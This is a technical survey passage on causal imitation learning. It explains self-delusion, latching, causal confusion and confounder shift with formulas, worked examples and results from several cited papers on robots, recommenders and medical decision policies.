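In 2021, Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to sequences of actions and proved that it remains necessary and sufficient. The analyst checks the actions in reverse order, redrawing the diagram for each one with all later choices made by the clone. In the redrawn diagram, the action must either pass the single-action test or have no remaining effect on the reward.

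The second option lets a later action make up for an earlier guess. Suppose the demonstrator's first action depends on something hidden, and a recorded sign of it appears only afterwards. The clone has to guess its first action. If that action affects the reward only through the second action, the clone can still match the demonstrator by basing its second action on the late sign alone.

To measure how the choice of inputs affects reward, Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random worlds for each of several diagrams. In a diagram that allows this kind of repair, clones with inputs chosen by the criterion missed the demonstrator's average reward by 0.04 percentage points, which is sampling error. Clones that used every recorded variable missed it by 0.26 points, which is still a small loss. The examples in which a clone loses half the reward are worst cases constructed to make it fail, and the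 criterion's failure does not show how much a typical clone would lose.

Both criteria also require someone to supply a correct causal diagram. The approach has been hard to use at all for robots, which have long tasks and many sensors. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, report that existing causal imitation methods perform poorly in this setting and that the sequential adjustment becomes impractical, and they propose two new algorithms. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, also allow for noise that neither the demonstrator nor the learner sees. They use the recorded history as an instrument, an outside source of variation that helps separate cause from correlation.

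### A learner that takes its own choice as evidence

When the hidden variable is a context, a learner with memory may be able to infer it. In the log, the demonstrator's earlier actions are good evidence of the context. For example, a doctor who has twice chosen the aggressive treatment has probably seen that the patient is grey and drowsy. At deployment, however, the earlier actions in memory are the learner's own, so they don't provide the same evidence.

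Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what goes wrong with an example of two boxes, told here with doors. One of two doors pays, each with probability 1/2, and the demonstrator knows which. Let $z$ be the paying door. In the log, the demonstrator opens each door half the time and always wins. A learner fits this log perfectly and then has to choose a door without knowing $z$. It picks door 1 at random. If it now updates on that pick as it would on the demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

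$$P(z{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1)}{P(a{=}1)} = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = 1$$

The learner is now certain that door 1 pays. Had it picked door 2, it would have been just as certain of door 2. A random pick contains no information about the prize, so the right probability is still 1/2:

$$P(z{=}1 \mid do(a{=}1)) = P(z{=}1) = \tfrac12$$

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. It is harmless in a one-shot game, because the learner has already opened the door, but it does harm when the learner could still switch doors. Suppose an episode has many rounds, the demonstrator picks the paying door 90% of the time, and a lamp signals after each pick whether that door pays, with 30% of signals wrong. If the learner picks door 1 and the lamp signals that it doesn't pay, the correct probability that door 1 pays is 0.3. The deluded learner multiplies the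 odds on door 1 by 9 for its own pick and by 3/7 for the signal, which leaves it 79% sure that door 1 pays. If it picks door 1 again and gets the same signal, it is 94% sure.

If the learner picks as the demonstrator would under the learner's current belief, a wrong belief can sustain itself whenever the demonstrator's picks are more reliable than the lamp. If the lamp is more reliable, the learner eventually finds the right door despite its error. This means a more reliable demonstrator is more dangerous to imitate in this way.

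The remedy is to treat one's own past actions as interventions. With $o_i$ for what the learner observes after action $a_i$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(z \mid a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) \propto P(z) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid z)\, P(o_i \mid z, a_i)$$

$$P(z \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) \propto P(z) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(o_i \mid z, a_i)$$

The second formula drops the factor $P(a_i \mid z)$, so the learner learns from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. To act, it draws a value of $z$ from this distribution and does what the demonstrator would do given that value, which is called Thompson sampling. Whether an action is evidence about $z$ depends on the causal order. If somebody placed the prize behind whichever door the learner had chosen, the choice would determine where the prize is.

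Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-armed bandit, a game with five levers ("arms"). The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the demonstrator pulls the best one 60% of the time. Over 20 rounds, two of the three learners that conditioned on their own actions settled on a wrong arm. All three learners that treated their actions as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best one.

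The second formula requires a model of how $z$ affects what the learner observes. If the demonstrator is available during training, the learner doesn't need an explicit model. The learner acts, and the demonstrator, who knows $z$, names the action it would have taken at that point. Training then raises the probability the learner gives to that action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching.

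A fixed log does not allow this. Once the learner's action differs from the logged one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next, and another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from an episode with a different $z$. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem and attributed it to the confounding itself, since it remains even if the log contains every possible sequence. An assumption about the hidden variable has to come from outside the log, as it did for the two worlds that share a log.

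The effect is small when observations soon reveal the context. When they don't, it may matter for language models, which learn from text by people who knew things the text leaves out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text the model continues. In the training data, people who stated a name confidently usually knew it was right, so the model may go on to treat its guess as fact.

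Douglas and colleagues leave experiments on full-scale language models for future work, but current work on such models does include demonstrators with extra information. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model works on tasks with hints taken from earlier successful runs. It was told never to mention the hints but did not reliably comply. A model trained to imitate the runs with hints, without seeing the hints itself, would be in the learner's position, but the work with hints is not itself a test of self-delusion.

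### Is self-delusion a form of confounding?

Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that the self-delusions they describe are "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding", although their main text calls the hidden variable a confounder. Douglas and colleagues classify self-delusion as causal confounding and regard it as the problem Zhang and colleagues had already described.

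The two-door example partly supports Douglas and colleagues. The probability of winning given the chosen door is 1 in the log, but 1/2 when somebody picks a door without knowing $z$. Using the first probability in place of the second is confounding bias as defined earlier, and the same hidden variable causes it.

But the two errors arise at different times. Ordinary confounding bias arises when a learner estimates the effect of an action from the log, and it affects even learners with no memory. Self-delusion arises while the learner acts, and it can affect even a learner that knows the true values of $P(z)$, $P(a \mid z)$ and $P(o \mid z, a)$ and so has nothing left to estimate. Such a learner can correct the error by switching to the second updating formula, but a learner that has only the log usually cannot calculate that formula. The footnote goes too far in calling the errors "unrelated",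 but the distinction is useful.

Self-delusion is not identical to the problem Zhang and colleagues describe. A clone of the tail-light driver earns 0.5 because it cannot see the light, and correcting the beliefs it forms from its own actions would not change that.

An experiment by Douglas and colleagues separates the two losses. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recordings of experts opening a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, while the other five had settings that changed from game to game and that only the experts knew. The trained model predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses, as it always had for the experts. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, cut a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%,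 because it still lacked the experts' information about the five changing switches.

### Latching onto the first action

Engineers in driving and robotics had long noticed that clones with memory tend to repeat their last action, such as steering, braking or accelerating. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls this latching and traces it to self-delusion. The paper compares clones trained on a log with learners that practise in the environment, for example by DAgger, in which the learner acts and the demonstrator labels the situations the learner reaches.

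Their main theorem concerns the gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's average reward per step as episodes become very long. For a learner that practises with a demonstrator's corrections,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \text{gap} \;\le\; H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the learner's long-run error in matching the demonstrator in situations that the learner itself reaches, and $H$ limits how much the demonstrator would lose in recovering from one mistake. For a clone trained on the log, the bound is a running total:

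$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \text{gap} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big)$$

The term $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the clone's error at step $t$ in situations that the demonstrator reached, and $\delta_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the error from relying on the history so far in place of the context. The first bound counts only long-run error, so early mistakes drop out of it, but they stay in the second sum permanently. A further theorem shows that for some problems the clone really does lose reward, so the gap is not just the result of a loose bound. In these problems, the clone's error on the demonstrator's histories shrinks to zero as the histories get longer, but its average reward never reaches the demonstrator's.

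Swamy and colleagues then ran a five-armed bandit for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each setting. They varied how often the demonstrator chose a wrong arm and how often the feedback was false. Learners that treated their own actions as interventions matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information. Learners that treated their own actions as the demonstrator's matched it at some settings and failed at others, with sharp boundaries between the settings where they succeeded and those where they failed. In a failing case, the learner picked its first arm at random and kept pulling it to the end, so it was right in about one trial in five. These learners used the demonstrator's exact policy in their updating formulas, so the failure was not caused by too little data or poor training. As in the two-door game, a demonstrator that made more mistakes was safer to copy, because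 its choices were weaker evidence of which arm was right.

Trained networks showed a similar pattern on two simulated robots. Each robot had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes, and only the demonstrator saw the target from the start. Giving the learner the last five time steps sharply lowered reward for clones but not for DAgger learners. This is modest support for the theory, since each method had only four runs.

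Practice helps because it produces histories that the log lacks, in which the learner made the mistakes and someone who knows the context supplies the right next action. The learner can tell from these histories that its own earlier choices are not evidence about the context. Swamy and colleagues conclude that such interaction is necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. Their sufficiency result requires that the context can eventually be inferred from the history and that early mistakes are recoverable. Their necessity result shows that clones fail on certain problems, so offline methods may still work on others.

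These results don't contradict the negative results of Zhang and Kumor, who require the learner to match the demonstrator's reward over the whole episode, whereas Swamy and colleagues allow any finite number of early mistakes. Swamy and colleagues also assume that the hidden context persists, so their guarantee does not cover a hidden variable that changes at every step.

### When the misleading variable is in the log

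A clone can also fail when the log contains everything the demonstrator used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking in the log very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone drives badly. The same network learns to watch for pedestrians when the dashboard is masked out.

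De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the clone's inputs in several simple control tasks and video games. Clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than clones without it but scored lower in play. The researchers also cite an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, where clones given the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better but drove a little over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

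This failure is called causal confusion, and the case where a clone repeats its previous action is called the copycat problem, a name from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). The repetition can look exactly like latching, but the previous action carries different information in the two cases. In causal confusion, the current observation already contains what the demonstrator responded to, so the previous action is a redundant shortcut that engineers can suppress. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) lists attempts to do so, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. With a hidden context, the demonstrator's past actions are evidence about something the log omits, and a clone must use them to predict the log as well as possible. Removing the history then prevents latching, but it also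 removes the learner's only means of working out the context.

Recent robots trained on demonstrations still show causal confusion. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf sideways or upright, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the sideways pull was paired with a white background. In tests against a white background, the policy often pulled sideways when it should not have, and succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) finds that large general-purpose robot policies also rely on backgrounds and textures more than on the object they are meant to handle.

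### Robots with memory in 2026

Robots that learn from people still have difficulty with memory. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on demonstrations by people who controlled it remotely. The four tasks require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without reopening the ones already checked. Policies that saw only the present succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and policies that also saw a plain series of past images succeeded 12.8% of the time. One policy that saw past images sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper. When a separate vision-language model picked out a few key moments, such as a drawer opening, and the policy saw only those, success rose to 53.6%.

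Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the failure to demonstrations covering too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows rapidly with length, and a robot that makes mistakes soon has a history unlike any demonstration. Their evidence fits this explanation. On one task, a policy using plain history matched the key-moment method once there were enough demonstrations. That should not happen if the cause is self-delusion, because adding more of the same data doesn't remove it.

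Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found that adding history to a policy's inputs improved its fit to the demonstrations but could lower its success. Lack of data cannot explain this result, because the demonstrations came from scripts that move a simulated robot arm in a human-like way and can generate an effectively unlimited supply. Park and Levine leave two explanations open. One is causal confusion, and the other is that any policy with more inputs is more exposed to unfamiliar situations. Each script follows a plan that the data omit, but the plan is not a hidden confounder because it affects the outcome only through the arm's movements.

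A robot may also have a memory but make little use of it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on pairs of different histories that led to the same present scene, so only the history determined the right target. The robot chose that target in 6 of 32 runs on one task and 8 of 32 on the other. Swapping the history changed the robot's joint movements about a ninth as much as changing the random seed did.

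## When the hidden variable is distributed differently at deployment

The failures described so far can all occur when the learner faces the same mix of situations as the demonstrator. Confounder shift is a difference in the hidden variable's distribution between the log and deployment. For example, a policy learned from one hospital's records may be used at another where more patients look ill. Such a shift can make a policy fail even if the log contains no confounding bias.

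### Three expected rewards

Whether a policy still works after the move depends on which expected reward it relies on. For a single decision, the observational average $\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, a]$ weights each kind of patient by $P(u \mid s, a)$, so it depends on the demonstrator's rule and on how common each value of $u$ is. The interventional average $\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, do(a)]$ weights them by $P(u \mid s)$, so it depends only on how common each value is. The average within one kind of patient, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, a, u]$, depends on neither and changes only if the biology changes.

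Suppose a new drug works only for patients with an unrecorded genetic variant ($u=1$), while the standard drug works half the time for everyone. In the log, 80% of patients have the variant, compared with 20% at the new hospital. The demonstrator knows $u$ and gives the new drug to 90% of patients with the variant and 10% of those without it.

| Success rate of the new drug | Log, $P(u{=}1)=0.8$ | New hospital, $P(u{=}1)=0.2$ |
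|---|---|---|
| Among patients this demonstrator would give it to | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| If every patient receives it | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Among patients with $u=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Among patients with $u=0$ | 0 | 0 |

A learner that removes all the confounding bias estimates the new drug's success rate at 0.80, which is correct for the hospital that supplied the log. It therefore chooses the new drug over the standard one, and at the new hospital its treatment succeeds 20% of the time instead of 50%. A randomised trial at the first hospital would have given the same estimate and led to the same mistake.

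Knowing the new distribution of $u$ isn't enough to predict the success rate at deployment if the log omits $u$. An overall rate of 0.80 could come from a drug that works for everyone with the variant and nobody else, for 80% of both groups, or for 75% of patients with the variant and everyone without it. The rate at the new hospital would be 0.20, 0.80 or 0.95, respectively.

A shift in the distribution of $u$ leads to the wrong choice only if the best action depends on $u$, whereas confounding requires that $u$ affected the demonstrator's choice. In the sepsis ward, the aggressive treatment was better for both ill-looking and well-looking patients. If only a third of patients looked well instead of two thirds, the aggressive treatment's success rate would fall from 42% to 33% and the mild treatment's from 28% to 22%, so the aggressive treatment would still be better. In the variant where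 the aggressive treatment helps only a tenth of ill-looking patients, the mild treatment becomes better overall once fewer than two sevenths of patients look well.

The separation holds less well over several decisions. When $u$ is a context, earlier treatments partly determine which patients reach a given state at a later step, so $P(u \mid s)$ also depends on the policy that chose those treatments.

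Work on related problems also distinguishes hidden confounding from distribution shift. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) presents a statistical test for digital twins, simulations meant to behave like a particular real system. It describes distribution shift as "a separate issue to unobserved confounding", and warns that the test may mislead if conditions change between testing and deployment. Liao and colleagues also treat the two as separate problems that often occur together, and a later section covers their method for transferring results between populations.

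### Matching the demonstrator under the wrong mix

Tennenholtz and colleagues study a learner that, unlike the new hospital's, can see the context $z$ once it starts to act. The log records the states and actions of an expert who knew $z$ and acted optimally, but it omits $z$ and the rewards. Contexts have the distribution $\nu_e$ in the log and $\nu_o$ where the learner acts, and the learner doesn't know $\nu_e$. The learner can practise in the environment, at first without a reward signal.

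The learner cannot simply copy what the expert did in each context, since the log doesn't pair actions with contexts. It can, however, try to match how often the expert took each action in each state. For a policy $\pi$ and a context distribution $\nu$, this frequency is

$$d^{\pi}_{\nu}(s,a) = \sum_z \nu(z)\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t P^{\pi}(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid z)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The ambiguity set contains every deterministic policy whose frequencies at deployment equal the expert's frequencies in the log:

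$$\Upsilon = \big\{\pi' : d^{\pi'}_{\nu_o}(s,a) = d^{\pi^*}_{\nu_e}(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a\big\}$$

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a tiny environment. The numbers used here are not from their paper. An agent starts at A and moves to B or C, where it stays. Only B gives a reward in context 1, and only C does in context 2, so the expert goes to B in the first and C in the second. Context 1 makes up 80% of the log but 20% of episodes at deployment.

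| Policy | Visits to B under the log's mix | Visits to B at deployment | Reward at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's policy | 80% | 20% | 1 |
| The reverse in each context | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Always B | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 0.8 |

B appears in 80% of the logged episodes. At deployment, the only deterministic policy that reproduces this figure goes to C in context 1 and to B in context 2, so a learner that matches the log perfectly earns nothing. The value of always going to B falls from 0.8 to 0.2, as the new drug's does. A clone that ignores the context and goes to B in a random 80% of episodes would earn 0.32. The matching learner does worse than the clone because it uses the context to match the log's 80% figure, which is the wrong target.

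Matching can be ambiguous even without a shift. If each context makes up half of the log and half of deployment, the expert's policy and its reverse both visit B half the time, and both belong to the ambiguity set. Theorem 1 in the paper covers this unshifted case and shows that any policy in the set could be the optimal one for some reward function, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for each step that agrees with that policy. A learner without rewards therefore cannot rule out any of them.

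The paper's suggestion for the unshifted case is to draw a policy from the set at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. If a share $\alpha$ of the set is optimal, the average return is at least

$$\alpha\, v^* + (1-\alpha) \min_{\pi \in \Upsilon} v(\pi)$$

where $v^*$ is the best possible return. In the half-and-half example this gives 0.5. Under the 80-to-20 shift it gives nothing, since the set contains only the reversed policy.

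### When imitation can fail completely

Theorem 2, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call catastrophic imitation, concerns an unknown shift. It assumes at least as many contexts as actions, and that the context doesn't affect how actions change the state, though it may affect the reward. Under these conditions, two expert policies exist that could have produced the same log, each from its own mix of contexts. Each policy is optimal for one reward function and the worst possible for another.

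The proof follows the A, B and C example. A log with 80% of visits to B could come from an expert who prefers B in context 1, in a population where context 1 makes up 80% of episodes. It could equally well come from an expert who prefers B in context 2, in a population where context 2 makes up 80%. Observing the mix of contexts at deployment doesn't help, because the mix behind the log is still unknown. An analyst who learned from another source that context 1 made up 80% of the log could identify the expert's policy here, but couldn't do so if the two contexts had been equally common.

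This result shows that a log can be this uninformative, but not that typical logs are. The assumption about transitions matters because, if patients' states change differently in different contexts, the recorded states contain clues about $z$.

Theorem 3 covers the opposite case, in which the transitions may depend on the context but the reward doesn't. According to the theorem, every policy in the ambiguity set is then optimal, provided that every context at deployment occurs in the log. The proof correctly shows that the learner earns at deployment what the expert earned in the log, because two policies with the same frequencies earn the same return if rewards depend only on states and actions. But the expert's logged return may not be the best available at deployment, and the proof doesn't account for this.

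A counterexample needs only three types of patient. Type 1 is incurable, and a certain treatment always cures types 2 and 3. The reward is 1 for a cure, whatever the type. In the log, 80% of patients are type 1, 10% are type 2 and 10% are type 3. The expert treats types 2 and 3, so 20% of patients are treated and cured, and the rest are neither. At deployment, 20% are type 1, 20% are type 2 and 60% are type 3. A learner that treats only type 2 at deployment reproduces the log's treatment and cure rates exactly, but it cures only 20% of patients, when treating type 3 as well would cure 80%.

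Under the weaker guarantee, the learner still does no worse than the expert did in the log, which rules out the catastrophic failure in Theorem 2. An extension in the paper supports a similar guarantee when the context affects the reward only slightly. If the reward is always within $\epsilon$ of some function of the state and action alone, the learner's return is at most $2\epsilon$ below the expert's logged return.

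Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the context-free case in a grid world with four rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal worth $+1$ and avoid a mine worth $-1$. The walls affected movement but not reward. They were omitted from the expert's log, but the learner could see them when it acted. The researchers changed how often different wall layouts occurred and kept the goal and mine distributions the same. The learner reached comparable rewards with and without the shift, averaged over five runs.

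A limit on the size of the shift can also help in principle. If the odds of each context change by at most a factor $\Gamma$, the expert's policy reproduces the logged frequencies to within $\Gamma - 1$ at deployment, so the learner can search among policies that match them to within that margin. However, frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules out no policies once $\Gamma$ reaches 2, and a context whose probability falls from 80% to 20% has its odds changed by a factor of 16.

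### Reweighting whole episodes

A learner that receives rewards while it practises can use the log more safely. One natural approach is to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the expert's frequencies:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu_o}^{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, D\big(d^{\pi}_{\nu_o} \,\|\, d^{\pi^*}_{\nu_e}\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two distributions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With no shift, the expert's policy has the highest reward and no penalty. Under the 80-to-20 shift, the penalty pulls the learner towards the reversed policy, and would outweigh the reward if $\lambda$ were large enough.

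Corrective trajectory sampling, the remedy in the paper, compares the learner with the most favourable mix of contexts instead of the mix in the log:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu_o}^{\pi}[r] - \lambda \min_{\nu_s} D\big(d^{\pi}_{\nu_o} \,\|\, d^{\pi^*}_{\nu_s}\big)$$

The algorithm cannot set the mix $\nu_s$ directly, because the log omits the contexts. But each logged episode has a single context from start to finish, so giving some episodes more weight than others changes the mix. The procedure repeats the following steps:

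1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Try many weightings of the expert's episodes, always keeping each episode whole.
3. Keep the weighting that makes the expert's visits most similar to the learner's.
4. Turn the remaining difference into a bonus or penalty for each state and action.
5. Improve the policy on the real reward combined with this bonus.

The expert's policy now has no penalty at deployment, because some weighting of the log makes B appear in 20% of it. In this small example, the reversed policy and the policies that always go to B or always go to C also have no penalty, because some weighting matches each of them. Only the reward can distinguish these four policies, so the method needs online reward.

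In a richer task, the log is still useful. No weighting of successful feeding episodes resembles waving a spoon in the air, so the robot can learn from the penalty how to bring food to a mouth. It then learns from the reward which motion suits which patient.

An idealised version of the algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of the best value of this objective after on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples, assuming that the reinforcement learning step in round $k$ is accurate to within $1/\sqrt{k}$ (Theorem 4). The expert's policy solves the objective if every context at deployment also occurs in the log. The theorem doesn't establish that using the log speeds up learning. Tennenholtz and colleagues leave that question open in theory and examine it by experiment.

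### Simulated caregivers and recommendations

The first experiments used a simulated robot that helps disabled people with feeding, dressing, bathing and drinking. The hidden context included the person's gender, body size, type of impairment and preferences about how fast and firmly the robot touches them. The simulator drew people from its default population at deployment, but for the log it drew each person from an altered population with probability $\beta$, the strength of the shift. In one altered population, the share of men was 80% instead of 30%, and the share of people with a tremor was 70% instead of 20%.

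Tennenholtz and colleagues compared learners at $\beta=0.3$ and $\beta=0.8$, with five runs for each. All of them received online reward, but it was sparse and gave no credit for merely moving closer to the goal. The strength of the shift strongly affected success in feeding, drinking and dressing. Learners that used the expert's log, with or without the correction, learned better policies than the same algorithm without a log. Correcting for the shift could improve performance considerably further. The paper reports these results as learning curves, so the size of the benefit is hard to state precisely.

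An imitator trained without rewards did much worse under a strong shift. In a simulated recommender system, it chose lists of ten documents for users with 20 hidden characteristics. It had learned from 100 episodes of an optimal expert who saw all 20. As the shift grew, users at deployment became closer to a mirror image of those in the log. At full strength, a characteristic that averaged about 0.27 in the log averaged 0.71 at deployment, and another fell by the same amount.

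The imitator reached the optimal score with no shift, but its score fell as the shift increased, and with the fully mirrored population it reached a catastrophic policy. Its training objective, which measured how well it matched the expert's visits, still indicated success, so a developer who watched only that objective would have had no warning. This is the same failure as in the A, B and C example, on a larger scale.

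When the learner also received reward, it could benefit from the log despite a strong shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues chose these user populations to test extreme cases and point out that they may not be realistic. The experiments show that the failure can occur in a fairly complex simulation, but they don't measure how often it occurs in real recommender systems.

### A change in what the learner can see

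A hospital might replace its blood analyser and get slightly different readings from the same kinds of patients. The distribution of $u$ stays the same, but the link between $u$ and the recorded measurement changes. The learner might also lose a variable, as in the masked Atari games described in a later section on worst-case methods. These changes can look like confounder shift because a policy that worked in one place fails in another, but they need different remedies.

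*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) separates the two kinds of change. The expert acts on the recorded state $s$ and on a hidden variable $u$ from the previous step, by a fixed rule $\pi_E(s,u)$. The learner sees $s$ and a noisy measurement $w$ of $u$. A cloned policy that uses $w$ depends on how $w$ measures $u$, while one that ignores $w$ still depends on how $u$ and $s$ are related in the log.

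Their alternative is to ask what the expert would most often do if somebody set the state to $s$ from outside:

$$P(a \mid do(s)) = \sum_u \mathbf{1}\{\pi_E(s,u) = a\}\, P(u)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the expert would choose $a$ and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't contain $w$, so a new analyser leaves the target unchanged. So does a change in how patients' states evolve, provided that $u$ keeps the same overall distribution. But the formula does contain $P(u)$, so confounder shift can change the target. Bo and Ghassami bound the change in any action's probability by $\sum_u |P_{\text{log}}(u) - P_{\text{new}}(u)|$. If $u$ is binary and the probability of one value falls from 80% to 20%, this sum is 1.2, and the bound is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

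Their simulations fit this analysis. A clone that used only the state got worse when the state's relation to $u$ changed, and a clone that also used measurements got worse when the measurement process changed. The proposed method, which estimates the interventional target from the noisy measurements, was stable in both cases.

Bo and Ghassami then used hourly intensive-care records, with lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) as the hidden variable. The records contained no treatments, so they simulated a clinician who chose among three levels of support from the vital signs and the previous lactate value. The test patients had longer stays and higher lactate, and both clones made more errors on them, while the proposed method stayed accurate. Since higher lactate means a different $P(u)$, the formula alone doesn't guarantee this stability. The most common choice in each state must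 have stayed much the same in these data. The score also measures agreement with a simulated clinician, and a clinician's most common choice isn't always the best treatment.

### A compass in a changing wind

A shift in a hidden variable can also change what a sensor reading means. Tagor and colleagues built simulated mazes in which a four-legged "ant" robot walks through a hidden wind. The demonstrator sees which way the robot's body points, while the learner sees a compass reading that the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass helps predict the demonstrator's turns because the wind has a stable pattern. When the wind's distribution changes, the same reading corresponds to a different orientation, and a learner that relies on it walks into walls. In a second set of mazes, hidden ground tremors disturb a humanoid robot's vibration sensor.

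Tagor and colleagues trained two versions of each of four imitation algorithms. One used every recorded variable, including the compass or vibration sensor. The other used a window of recent steps and only the variables that passed the causal criterion for sequences of actions, so it left out that sensor. The table gives the percentage of successful runs after the hidden variable's distribution changed.

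| Maze | Demonstrator | Cloning, all variables | Cloning, selected variables | Best algorithm, selected variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the ant mazes, all four algorithms failed completely when they used every variable. The differences in the large humanoid maze are within the margin of error, since even the demonstrator rarely succeeded there. Plain cloning on selected variables also performed worse in the longer mazes, where small errors accumulated until the robot reached places the demonstrator had never been. The best algorithms in the last column used the simulator during training, so their results are not purely offline.

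Tagor and colleagues plot training curves for three algorithms. For each, the two versions earned similar returns while the wind or tremors kept their original distribution. The version with every variable sometimes did slightly better, because the compass was informative under that wind. A test on fresh episodes from the same conditions would therefore have shown no difference, or favoured the version that failed when the distribution changed.

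This is strong evidence that confounder shift can make an input dangerous to rely on, though only in mazes built to have that fault. It doesn't isolate the problem of the new drug, where the value of an action changes. Tagor and colleagues could remove the compass because they knew the causal diagram and the other sensors gave the robot enough information to walk. Someone working with a real log would have to find out which variables to distrust.

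### Policies that use only stable variables

Data from several places may reveal which variables those are. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies single decisions with logs from several labelled environments, such as hospitals. It assumes that the logged actions depended only on recorded variables, so the actions are not confounded. The hidden variable instead connects the patient's recorded features to the reward. In one application, choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic factors are hidden and the environment is a stand-in for the patient's continent.

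In their main example, $u$ is hidden, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are recorded, and $e$ labels the environment:

$$x_1 = \gamma_e u + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \alpha_e + \text{noise}$$

$$r = \begin{cases} \beta_1 x_2 + u + \text{noise} & \text{if } a = 0 \\ \beta_2 x_2 - u + \text{noise} & \text{if } a = 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\gamma_e = 1$ in the log. When $x_1$ is high, $u$ is probably high too, so a learner prefers $a=0$ when $x_1$ is positive. If $\gamma_e = -1$ at deployment, the same rule picks the wrong action more than half the time. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, and $u$ and the noise in $x_1$ are both standard normal, then using $x_1$ gains about 0.56 per decision in the log's environment and loses about 0.56 in the new one, compared with a policy that uses only $x_2$.

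Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of recorded variables $S$ invariant if, under policies that use only those variables, the reward is independent of the environment once their values are known:

$$r \perp e \mid x_S$$

In the example, $x_2$ alone is an invariant set, and no set that includes $x_1$ is. To find such sets without a causal diagram, the learner compares the distribution of rewards across environments for each candidate set. A direct comparison can mislead because the logged policy may have used $x_1$, in which case $x_1$ affects the reward through the policy's actions. The learner therefore resamples the log to resemble data from a policy that uses only the candidate variables. Among the policies that rely on invariant sets, it chooses the one with the highest reward in the available environments.

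In every environment, the resulting policy does at least as well as always taking any one action. Under stronger assumptions, it also has the best worst-case reward of all policies. One of these assumptions is that for every environment there is another in which the recorded features look the same but the unstable ones contain no information about $u$. The method also requires that a set that is invariant across the observed environments stays invariant in new ones. Invariance across environments that barely differ, such as two hospitals with nearly identical patients, would be weak evidence for this.

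This example is closer to the new blood analyser than to the new drug, because the relation between $u$ and $x_1$ changes but the distribution of $u$ doesn't. If the environment changes $P(u)$ and $u$ directly affects the reward, the reward depends on the environment no matter which recorded variables the learner conditions on. Then no invariant set exists, and the guarantees don't apply. Invariant policies therefore protect against misleading features but not against the basic form of confounder shift.

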